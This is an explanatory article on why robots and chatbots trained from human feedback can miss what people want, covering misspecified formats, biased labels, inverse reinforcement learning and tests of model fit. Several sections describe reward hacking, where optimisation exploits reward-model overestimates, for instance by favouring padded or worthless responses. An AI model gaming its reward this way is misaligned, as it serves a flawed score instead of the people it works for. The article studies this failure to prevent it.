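There are three separate reasons a robot trained on feedback may not do what its owner wants. The format may be unable to express what the owner wants, as when a Markov reward has to make a robot walk in a circle through the two-door house. The owner may have given too little feedback. Or the learner may rely on a wrong model of how the owner's answers relate to what the owner wants. For example, it may treat the owner's judgment of a recording as a sum of the good things in it, when the owner is judging how sensible the robot's choices were.

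More feedback can make up for a shortage of data, but it can't correct a wrong format. When the owner of the coffee robot preferred recording A to B in eight of ten comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores was 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.79. After 1,000 comparisons in the same proportion, the standard error would be 0.079. The estimate would be more precise, but it still might not lead to good behaviour.

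If J is the value of a policy by the owner's own standard, the regret splits into three parts:

best J − J(learned) = [best J − J(format)] + [J(format) − J(limit)] + [J(limit) − J(learned)].

"Format" is the best policy that any specification in the format can guarantee, "limit" is the policy the learner would reach with unlimited feedback, and "learned" is the policy it reaches with the feedback it has. The first bracket is the regret caused by a poor format, and the last is the regret caused by limited data. The middle bracket includes the effect of a false link, but it can be positive even when the link is true. This is because the learner fits the feedback instead of minimising regret, and those goals differ when the format can't express the true preferences.

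### The nearest available answer

Learners usually pick the specification that makes the recorded answers most likely. Suppose people prefer one option to another with probability p, and a specification predicts q. Its average training loss on that pair exceeds the lowest possible loss by

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted answers. With unlimited data, the learner therefore ends up with the member of its format that has the smallest average divergence, where each pair counts in proportion to how often people compare it.

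If some member of the format matches the truth on every pair, its divergence is 0 however people choose the pairs. Otherwise, which member has the lowest divergence depends on the pairs people compare. In the 70% cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, equal numbers of comparisons gave all three answers the same score. If nobody compares C with A, scores that put A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C fit the two remaining pairs perfectly. But these scores also predict that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The divergence is 0 on both pairs in the data and 0.74 on the missing one.

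Intermediate cases give other answers. In this table, the rest of the comparisons are split evenly between the other two pairs:

| Share of comparisons that are A against C | Top-scoring answer | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 84% |
| One in ten | A | 71% |
| One in three | All tie | 50% |
| One in two | C | 42% |

People's preferences are the same in every row. A developer who checks the reward model on fresh comparisons, drawn the same way as the training data, can't find the problem in the top row, because the model predicts every comparison correctly.

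### Optimisation leaves the data behind

A wrong prediction about a pair that nobody compares can still do harm, because the trained system may have to choose between the two. Training pushes the system toward whatever scores highest, which is often something rare in the data.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call the result an error-regret mismatch. The reward model has a low average error, but the policy that maximises it has high regret. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except one, which makes up 0.1% of the data. A good response is worth 1 and this one is worth 0, but the model scores it 1.1. The average error is only 0.0011, yet a system that maximises the score gives the worthless response every time and gets a true value of 0 instead of 1.

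A low enough error does rule this out. If every transition makes up at least a share m of the data, an average error of ε leaves no single transition off by more than ε/m. By the bound given earlier for Markov rewards, the regret is then at most

2ε / ((1 − γ)m).

With a discount factor of 0.9, a smallest share of 1% and an average error of 0.0001, the regret is at most 0.2, out of a possible 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

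Fluri and colleagues prove that, for a given environment and a data distribution that covers it, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. How low the error must be depends on the least-covered case's share of the data. A language model can produce so many responses that this share is practically 0.

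Careful sampling cannot always solve the problem either. If 1,000 bad policies share no transitions, the transitions of at least one of them make up no more than 0.1% of the data, however the developer collects it.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from a starting model. Suppose the starting model gives a useless response, worth 0, with probability one in a million, and the reward model scores it 3. Every other response is worth 1 and is scored 1. The average error on the starting model's own responses is then 0.000003. If the penalty's weight β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the useless response by exp(20), and the trained system gives that response 99.8% of the time. At β = 0.2, the figure is 2%. The penalty protects against this if it is strong compared with the largest error, which can be large even when the average error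 is tiny.

Developers can also collect new feedback on the behaviour that optimisation produces. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward. They train a policy on it, ask for comparisons between that policy's runs and those of a safe reference policy, learn a correction to add to the reward, and repeat. When the hand-written reward ranks a pair differently from the person, the method tends to lower the reward of the run the person disliked, because optimisation exploits overestimates. On a set of tasks known to provoke such exploitation, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

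This correction repairs the part of the loss that comes from where the data lie. It adds a number to each transition's reward, so the repaired reward is still Markov and can't express a preference for walking in a circle any better than the original could.

### People who judge decisions

Most systems that learn from pairs of short clips rely on the assumption that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to pick the one with the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a simple reason to doubt this. Suppose a vehicle receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, so under the usual assumption people would choose each equally often.

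One proposal is that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much its choices lower the best return the vehicle can achieve. This applies regret to a few steps instead of a whole policy. The vehicle heading for the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With the logistic curve, 98% of people would prefer the clip with no regret.

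To test this, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step usually cost a dollar or two. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On held-out comparisons, the average loss was 0.69 for assigning every choice a 50% chance, 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.57 for regret. Regret clearly describes people's choices better than summed rewards, but it leaves much of their behaviour unexplained.

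When the researchers trained policies on these comparisons, the difference mattered mostly when data were scarce. Both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret assumption did so more often with about 90 or fewer. The researchers had, however, collected a second batch of clips solely to improve the summed-reward learner's performance, and without that batch it did worse than a policy that moved at random. Its success therefore depended on which pairs people compared, as in the cycle.

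If a learner assumes summed rewards but people really answer by regret, it learns the advantage of each action, according to a follow-up paper by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state. In the one-door house with a discount factor of 0.9, the advantages are 0 for both moves of the shuttling robot, −0.53 for idling in the kitchen and −0.07 for waiting in the study.

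The learner mistakenly treats these numbers as rewards, but this does no harm here. Shuttling is the only policy that never incurs a loss, so it stays optimal, even if an engineer wrongly sets the discount factor to 0.5, a setting at which the original reward would make the robot wait. The advantages are also easier to learn from than the original reward, because each step's advantage already includes the effect of everything that follows.

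Problems arise when the learned numbers are only approximately right. Adding the same constant to every step's number changes no prediction about clips of equal length, so the data don't determine that constant. But the constant strongly affects what the robot does in a task that ends when it reaches a goal. If the learned number for the best actions is +0.1 instead of 0, the robot can collect 0.1 per step forever by never finishing. If the number is −0.1, the robot may end the task as fast as it can, even in a bad way.

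Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 90 small grid worlds, using 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, clips of one or two steps, and answers with and without noise, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared treating the learned numbers as rewards to add up with just taking the action with the highest number. The choice changed performance in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, which use did better followed from whether the robot could gain by going round in a loop. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, where nothing more happens and the reward is 0, pulled the best action's number towards 0 and so reduced the problem.

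This may help explain why training chatbots on comparisons works as well as it does. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of each reply, as though the conversation ended there. That is short-sighted if people rate a reply by its immediate rewards, but right if they already consider where the reply leads, because the score is then an advantage. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes the lasting appeal of the summed-reward assumption to its being simpler to use and to the large body of research that already builds on it.

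Even a true link can leave out something the owner needs. Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper includes a safe option worth 0 and a gamble equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. People who compare the outcomes without error prefer the win to nothing and nothing to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only at 11, but the learner can't determine which case it is in from any number of such answers. Some noise in the answers would help, as it does with groups of people who care to different degrees.

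### Labels that depend on the past

In the examples so far, a suitable reward existed and the learner went wrong elsewhere. When labels depend on history, the format itself is again the source of error. Suppose each recording shows a robot visiting the coffee machine once and the office once, and the owner approves only if the coffee came first. A reward that depends only on position gives both orders the same total when summed without discounting. If half the recordings show each order, the learner can do no better than predict an approval of 0.5 for every recording, which is wrong by 0.5 each time, however many recordings the owner labels.

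The trained robot then visits both places in whichever order is quicker. If the office is on the way to the coffee machine, the robot will always arrive there without coffee.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) studied learning from such labels in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. Their models were given only a total for each run and had to infer each step's contribution. In simulated tasks where rewards depended on earlier events, models that processed the run in order and kept a memory recovered the rewards accurately and trained successful policies. A model that scored each step on its own could not represent this dependence. As with reward machines, the memory helps only if the policy also has access to it.

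### Several kinds of feedback at once

A learner could rely on several kinds of feedback, since its assumption about how any one kind relates to the reward may be wrong. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns one shared reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. It uses a separate formula for how likely each kind of feedback is under a given reward, so nobody has to decide by hand how much each kind should count.

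The researchers then made the formulas false, one kind of feedback at a time, in simulated grid worlds. For comparisons, the learner assumed that people would pick the better option 99% of the time when average rewards differed by 1, but the simulated people chose almost at random. For demonstrations, it assumed a near-expert demonstrator, but the simulated one was very erratic. The researchers also added noise that the learner didn't expect to the ratings, and made the supervisor much slower to press the stop button than the learner assumed.

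On two of the tasks, with ten runs of each test, a learner with all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its usual performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. When the demonstrations were corrupted, it kept only 38% on one task and 50% on the other. Corrupting all four at once did about as much damage as corrupting the demonstrations alone. Learners with a single kind of feedback usually lost more performance, and one kept only 10%.

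The imbalance is striking because each learner had only one demonstration, compared with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The likely reason is that the learner treated each step of the demonstration as a near-perfect choice and so gave it great weight. False confidence in a link can do more harm than the amount of feedback would suggest.

The experiment is better evidence about noise than about bias. The corrupted comparisons carried almost no information, so a learner trained only on them would have failed even with the right formula. Real people may instead be consistently biased, for example towards longer answers, and four kinds of feedback from the same people could share that bias.

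### Inferring a reward from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, linking the two with a model of how people act on what they want. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determine which errors in that model are harmless for the three standard choices of model. They assume unlimited data, so more observation would not remove any of the errors they find.

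The simplest model assumes that people act optimally. The Boltzmann model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return available after that action and β sets how reliably the person chooses better actions. The maximum-entropy model assumes that people maximise their return plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole policy ordering right |
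|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often in every state and every action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The Boltzmann model is by far the most robust when its assumptions are wrong. It assumes that a person is equally careful everywhere. If someone is careful in the kitchen and careless in the study, the learned reward still has the right optimal policies, as long as the best action in each room is the one they take most often.

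People with systematic blind spots break that condition. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann behaviour concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. In the paper's tests, wrongly assuming Boltzmann behaviour did far more harm than the irrationality itself. When the learner modelled the irrationality correctly, some irrational people were easier to learn from than rational ones.

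The learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't properly assess the cheaper of two products and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper weighed both on their merits infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In extreme cases, the robot takes a person's choice for the worst one available and updates towards the opposite of what the person wants. Other mistakes about the options do much less harm, so a designer who is unsure of the options may be able to choose an assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

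A learner can't easily avoid a wrong model of behaviour by learning that model from the same data as the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* cites a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring the simplest overall explanation isn't enough for a learner to recover both a person's reward and how the person acts on it.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

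None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor, even a very small one. Suppose the owner of the one-door house has a discount factor of 0.9 and usually takes the best action. A learner watches the owner run the errands and knows how reliable the owner is, but assumes a discount factor of 0.89.

The owner's behaviour shows how much worse each action is than the best one, which is 0.526 for idling in the kitchen and 0.074 for waiting in the study. Many rewards are consistent with that. One of them pays

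- −0.526 for idling in the kitchen
- −17.8 for going to the study
- 2.126 for each step of waiting there
- 20 for going back to the kitchen.

At a discount factor of 0.89, this reward explains everything the owner did, and shuttling is the best policy. But at 0.9, shuttling is worth 1.05, while delivering one cup and then waiting is worth 1.33. An engineer who learns this reward and then plans with the correct discount factor gets a robot that waits, and the owner loses 0.66.

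The large numbers are a form of potential-based shaping, which changes no preferences at the discount factor it was built for. At any other discount factor it leaves a small remainder, and if the potentials are large enough, the remainder outweighs everything the owner cares about. A smaller error in the discount factor requires larger potentials to have this effect, but the behaviour doesn't limit their size. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the learned reward at a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar result for wrong transition probabilities and suggests that both results should hold for most models of behaviour.

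In the same house, the robot would have behaved well if the engineer had also used the wrong discount factor for planning. The two errors would have cancelled, because the best action under the learned reward would then have been the one the owner took most often. The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the owner values or to reuse the reward in a different house, but it does not imply that a robot will behave badly where it learned.

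### Why the theorems disagree

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They construct small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they also identify assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. Under those assumptions, better models of people reliably give better rewards.

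Many of their results assume strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-likelihood of the data curves downward by at least a fixed amount, whichever way the reward changes. Suppose that in a single Bradley–Terry comparison the true chance of preferring A is 70%, and a faulty model of the person shifts the learner's estimate to 75%. The estimated gap between the two options' scores then rises by 0.25. If the true chance is 99% and the estimate is 99.5%, the gap rises by 0.70, although the error in the probability is a tenth as large. The log-likelihood is much flatter near 99%, so a small error moves its peak a long way.

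In inverse reinforcement learning, adding shaping of any size with the discount factor the learner assumes leaves the probability of every action unchanged. The likelihood is then unchanged too, so the reward with −17.8 and 20 in it fits exactly as well as one with modest numbers. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a single reward fits best, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* objects that most real problems violate this assumption.

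Designers can often restore some curvature. A learner that chose the smallest rewards consistent with the owner's behaviour would assign rewards close to 0 to both moves in the house, and the robot would shuttle at either discount factor. Restricting the reward to a few features can have the same effect. Skalse and Abate describe an extreme case in which only one transition can have a non-zero reward. A wrong discount factor then does no harm, because it no longer affects which policies are optimal. Any such restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, so adding one replaces an error in the link with a possible error in the format.

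The two sides also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the straight-line distance between lists of rewards, which can be small for opposite preferences and large for identical ones. STARC avoids both problems but doesn't measure how much is at stake. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that, for any continuous model of behaviour, two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce behaviour that differs by an arbitrarily small amount.

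Suppose a person who hardly cares which way to turn goes left 50.1% of the time, and a learner records 49.9%. The learner infers the opposite preference, which is the largest error STARC can register. But if β is 1, the two directions differ in value by only 0.004, so the person loses only that much per mistaken choice. The theorem applies beyond indifference, because it also covers rewards of a fixed overall size, and shaping can make up most of that size. The learner also has to know β to conclude that the loss is as small as 0.004, because someone who cares intensely but acts almost at random would behave in the same way.

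### Bias that adds up

A learner that keeps asking for feedback as its behaviour changes avoids the worst gaps in coverage, but it still absorbs any bias in the answers. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this bias harms the learner's performance in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In each of K rounds, the learner tries a policy and asks M sources, which could be people or other AI systems, to compare the run with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the new run with some probability. Each source's probability of preferring it may differ from the ideal judge's, by a total of at most ω over all rounds.

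Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total regret of their algorithm is at most

√(K/M) + ω,

and they prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of these two terms. The square root is the cost of limited data, so it grows more slowly than the number of rounds and shrinks with more sources. The other term is the cost of the false link, and no number of sources reduces it, since they may all be wrong in the same direction.

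Ignoring the bias can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased has regret of about ω√K, or K if that is smaller. With K = 10,000 rounds, four sources and a total deviation of ω = 20, the careful algorithm's regret is about 50 + 20 = 70, while the regret from pooling can reach about 2,000. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are useful only for comparison.

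The formula also shows when hiring more labellers helps. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the bias and noise terms are equal at a total deviation of 50, an average of half a percentage point per round. Above that, the bias term is larger, and adding labellers with the same bias helps little.

These bounds are optimistic partly because of what Shi and colleagues assume. They let the reward depend on the whole history of a run, so the format is already expressive enough. They assume the learner knows the function that converts differences in reward into choices, and that it gets new comparisons covering what its policy does as the policy changes. They also treat one objective as correct and every disagreement with it as an error, although labellers may want different things.

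Even under these assumptions, the regret per round falls to zero only if the bias fades. If every source is off by 5 percentage points in every round, ω grows from 500 after 10,000 rounds to 5,000 after 100,000, so the guaranteed bound on regret never drops below about 0.05 per round.

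## How to notice a poor fit and choose a format

A score model may predict people's choices poorly because people answer inconsistently, which limits every format, or because scores don't fit their preferences, which limits only some formats. Telling these apart requires an estimate of how well any model could do. If a score model predicts 70% of choices and no model could predict more than 72%, there is little left to gain. But if a better model could predict 90%, the scores leave out much that would help predict them.

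### Asking the same question twice

Suppose people who see a question again give the same answer 60% of the time. If they choose their usual answer with probability q on every question, two answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 60% when q is about 72%. No model could then predict more than about 72% of their answers. If they are instead certain about a fifth of the questions and toss a coin on the rest, they still repeat 60% of their answers, but no model can predict more than 60%. In general, a repeat rate of a puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy between a and 1/2 + √((a − 1/2)/2).

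In the three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach on strong preferences is therefore between 74% and 85%. The paper's reward model predicted 73% of them, so a better model might gain 1 to 12 percentage points. This range is rough because it rests on 46 repeated comparisons.

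Repeating a question word for word reveals only random error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that people's inconsistency in two feedback datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent people flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper recommends also rewording questions and reordering the options. Even these checks miss some problems. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, even if the developer meant something else.

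### Completeness

The ceiling can also be estimated by fitting a much more flexible model to the same data and testing both models on comparisons that neither has seen. For pairwise comparisons, the flexible model could take both answers as input, which allows cycles. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turn the result into a single number. A model's completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that it attains:

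completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

If a coin toss correctly predicts 50% of choices, the score model 70%, and the flexible model 72%, the score model's completeness is (70 − 50)/(72 − 50), or 91%.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues used a lookup table as their flexible model. It predicts the most typical past answer to each question. They applied it to three kinds of human behaviour, each with its own measure of error:

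| What the model predicts | Naive error | Model's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much money a gamble is worth to people | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| People's first move in an unfamiliar game | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| The next flip when people invent coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Nearly all of the first model's seemingly large error comes from people valuing the same gamble differently. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several other economic models that are nearly complete on their data.

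A lookup table needs many answers to each question. The coin-toss data had about 164 for each opening sequence, but developers of language models usually collect one label per pair. They have to train a flexible model instead, and if it falls short of the true ceiling, they will overstate the score model's completeness. In the worked example, a true ceiling of 80% would lower the score model's completeness from 91% to 67%.

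More data helps to show whether this is happening. The accuracies might develop like this:

| Comparisons in training | Score model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 69.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 70% | 72% |

With 10,000 comparisons, the score model looks like the better choice. But its completeness comes out at 108%, which is impossible and shows that the flexible model needs more data. By 100,000 comparisons, the score model has stopped improving and the flexible model is more accurate. If an error persists as data grow but a more flexible model avoids it, the format is the likely cause. If both models level off at the same accuracy, noise is the more likely cause, though both could also lack the same information, such as who is answering.

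### When two kinds of feedback disagree

A reward fitted to people's comparisons should also predict their ratings. To check this, a developer can fit one reward to both kinds of feedback and a separate reward to each. If the separate rewards predict new feedback much better, no single reward in that format explains both kinds, at least under the assumed links between rewards and feedback.

Such conflicts occur in classic experiments, cited by Ghafouri and colleagues, in which people chose option A over option B but gave B the higher rating. No reward can explain this if a higher reward always means both a higher rating and being chosen more often. The conflict alone doesn't show whether the format is too poor, one of the assumed links from reward to ratings or choices is false, or people are forming their preferences as they answer.

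Agreement between two kinds of feedback is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems. In the two-door house, suppose the owner demonstrates walking in a circle equally often in each direction. A Markov reward fitted to these demonstrations treats all doors alike, and so does one fitted to equal numbers of comparisons between every pair of routes. The two rewards agree, but neither captures the owner's preference for circling. A flexible model would reveal the problem because it could predict that preference, while the Markov reward predicts 50% for every pair.

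### Why the missing 9% can matter

In the worked example, the score model is two percentage points less accurate than the flexible one. It could be slightly worse on every kind of question, which would probably do little harm. Or it could match the flexible model on 95.5% of comparisons and predict the opposite on the other 4.5%, where it would be right 28% of the time and the flexible model 72%. Suppose those comparisons all involve answers padded with impressive detail, which the score model overrates. Training on the scores would then make padded answers common, and regret would be high despite the low average error, because people would prefer the alternative 72% of the time.

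Completeness should therefore be measured again on the trained system's own answers. It can change a lot with the questions. The model of first moves that was 68% complete in the table was 97% complete on games where one move is much better than the others against a random opponent. Completeness also depends on the measure of error. A model that predicts 51% where the truth is 99% gets full credit for accuracy, but the training loss from earlier sections would penalise it.

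### Could the format fit anything?

High completeness has two possible explanations: people's preferences may really have the structure that the format assumes, or the format may be so flexible that it would fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, separate these explanations with a companion measure called restrictiveness:

1. Generate random data that obey a few basic rules, such as that people prefer more money to less.
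2. Fit the model to each random dataset, and divide its error by the error of a naive guess.
3. Average these ratios.

A model that fits everything scores 0, and one that never improves on the naive guess scores 1. The model of gambles in the earlier table is cumulative prospect theory, in which people can treat small chances as larger than they are. Here are four versions of it, tested on gambles with only gains:

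| What the model can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The value of money and two settings for probability | 95% | 0.29 |
| Two settings for probability | 91% | 0.49 |
| The value of money and one setting for probability | 84% | 0.43 |
| The value of money only | 18% | 0.81 |

The full version removes 71% of the naive error even on random data, so its 95% on real data is less impressive than it looks. The second version's completeness is four points lower, but it rules out far more. It also does better on both measures than the third version, which has the same number of adjustable settings.

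The same calculation works for preference scores. Suppose the log-odds for every pair of n answers are independent draws from one normal distribution, and the naive guess is 50% for every pair. The restrictiveness of a single score per answer, measured by squared error in log-odds, is then 1 − 2/n, which is 0.33 for three answers and 0.8 for ten. A good fit to three answers is therefore weak evidence that scores suit people's preferences, while a good fit to ten is much stronger evidence.

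Restrictiveness depends on which random data the analyst considers plausible. The full version of prospect theory scored between 0.17 and 0.41 under slightly different distributions of that data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) addresses a related concern in its measure of completeness, by lowering the score of a theory that gives much weight to parameter settings that fit badly.

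### Afriat's index

An older measure, from the economist Sydney Afriat, tests whether any utility function could explain someone's choices, assuming that more is always better. Suppose coffee costs $1 and tea $2 one week, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 coffees and 4 teas. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends $10 on 4 coffees and 2 teas. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8. The shopper passed over each basket when it was the cheaper one, so no such utility function fits both choices.

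Afriat's index is the largest share of the budget we can hold the shopper to without finding a contradiction in the choices. Here it is 0.8, because the choices are consistent if we allow the shopper to waste a fifth of the money. Perfectly consistent choices have an index of 1.

A high index can also come from an easy test. A shopper who spent the whole $10 each week but picked the mix at random would avoid a contradiction eight times out of nine at these prices. For this reason, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang cite studies that compare real people's indices with those of random choices. An index well below 1 suggests that no single score will describe the choices closely, but even an index of 1 doesn't show whether a particular format, such as a sum of Markov rewards, fits them.

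### Robots that notice a misfit

These tests need a body of data, but a robot may have to interpret a single push. Learners often treat β, the reliability term in the Boltzmann model, as known. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates β together with the objective. If β is low for every objective the robot can represent, those objectives probably leave out something the person cares about.

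For a push, the estimate depends on wasted effort. Suppose the robot knows only about its height above the table, and lowering its arm as far as the person did takes at least 3 units of force. The estimated confidence is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the actual force and the smallest force needed. A push of 3.2 units, almost straight down, gives a confidence about 13 times as high as a push of 5 units, mostly sideways. The robot then changes its objective less when a push is harder to explain.

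In one test, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's objectives covered keeping the cup away from a laptop, and 10 of the 12 demonstrations of this gave it high confidence in the right objective. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the objectives did not cover, the robot's confidence was low in every demonstration. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident in the wrong objective.

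In a separate study, another 12 people corrected the robot as it moved. Estimating confidence made no significant difference when the robot's objectives covered the correction, but it significantly reduced regret when they didn't. The robot still didn't learn what the person wanted then, such as keeping the cup upright, but it stopped changing other parts of its behaviour by mistake.

Low confidence after one demonstration can also mean that the person was clumsy. People found it hard to demonstrate staying close to the table in a way that matched the robot's formula, so single demonstrations were ambiguous. With all 12 together, the robot identified the right objective.

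Later methods try to find out what is missing. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature that the robot learned badly from one it lacks. It repairs the first by generating more varied training data and the second by asking the person for new data. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, estimate a separate confidence for each feature. If the distance to a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have been attending to something else. The robot says which feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take that feature into account.

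Demonstrations are hard work, so a follow-up by Merker, Walker and Bobu, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), has the robot ask for comparisons that focus on the features it is uncertain about. In simulation, when the robot could ask only a few questions, this did up to 30.8% better than a standard way of choosing them. Both papers assume that the robot starts with a list of every relevant feature, so neither solves the broader problem of a wish that the format can't express.

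### What a richer format costs

A developer who finds that a format fits poorly may still do better to keep it if data is limited. As a rule of thumb, fitting k numbers to N comparisons adds about k/(2N) to the average loss on new comparisons. For ten answers, scores need nine numbers and a full preference table needs 45. If the misfit of scores adds 0.01 to the loss, the table predicts better only after about 1,800 comparisons. For 1,000 answers and the same misfit, it takes about 25 million. With less data, the table loses more accuracy by fitting noise than it gains by capturing extra structure. Practical formats therefore add only a little structure, as general preference models do by representing each answer with a short vector.

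Robot designers face the same choice. According to *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023), a robot that learned directly from its raw observations could in principle capture everything a person cares about, but it would need a massive amount of varied human data. A robot that learned from a short list of features would need much less, but the designer will inevitably leave something out of the list.

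Richer formats also make a poor fit harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with more possible objectives can explain more of what people do, so a preference its format can't express may look like slight noise. Richer formats are often harder to optimise, and temporal logic lacks the learning guarantees of discounted reward. Subramani and colleagues advise engineers to know several formats and choose one to suit the task.

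### Goals and rewards in the hands of non-experts

People also have to be able to use the format. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2025) compared two formats among people who were mostly new to AI. A goal was a list of facts that had to be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the exit". A reward was a grid that set the points for taking each action while a given fact was true.

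Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote both a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier to get right. People often included facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. A reward can give points for such a step, but a goal that includes it is impossible to achieve.

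The marking favoured rewards somewhat. A goal that left out a required fact counted as wrong, while a reward that also allowed other behaviour counted as correct. Even a reward of 0 for everything would be correct by the paper's definition. Without the rewards that allowed other behaviour, the figure for rewards falls to 38%, which is still twice the figure for goals.

The lead disappeared in two follow-ups. When the videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. When another 15 people gave points only for facts, not actions, they got 67% of both right. A further 15 people saw a specification and chose which of three videos it would produce, and they were right for 93% of goals and 91% of rewards.

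Goals were still easier to work with. In the main study, writing a reward took 81% longer than writing a goal and required more mental effort, and 87% of participants found goals easier to specify. The tasks had only six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness, so the results don't show that non-experts could write a good reward for a real household. But they suggest that presentation can matter more than format. When a few facts in a video were highlighted, the share of correct goals rose from 18% to 73%, a far bigger difference than the one between goals and rewards in any of the tests. People could usually tell what a specification would make a robot do, so showing them that behaviour before training might catch many of their mistakes in either format.
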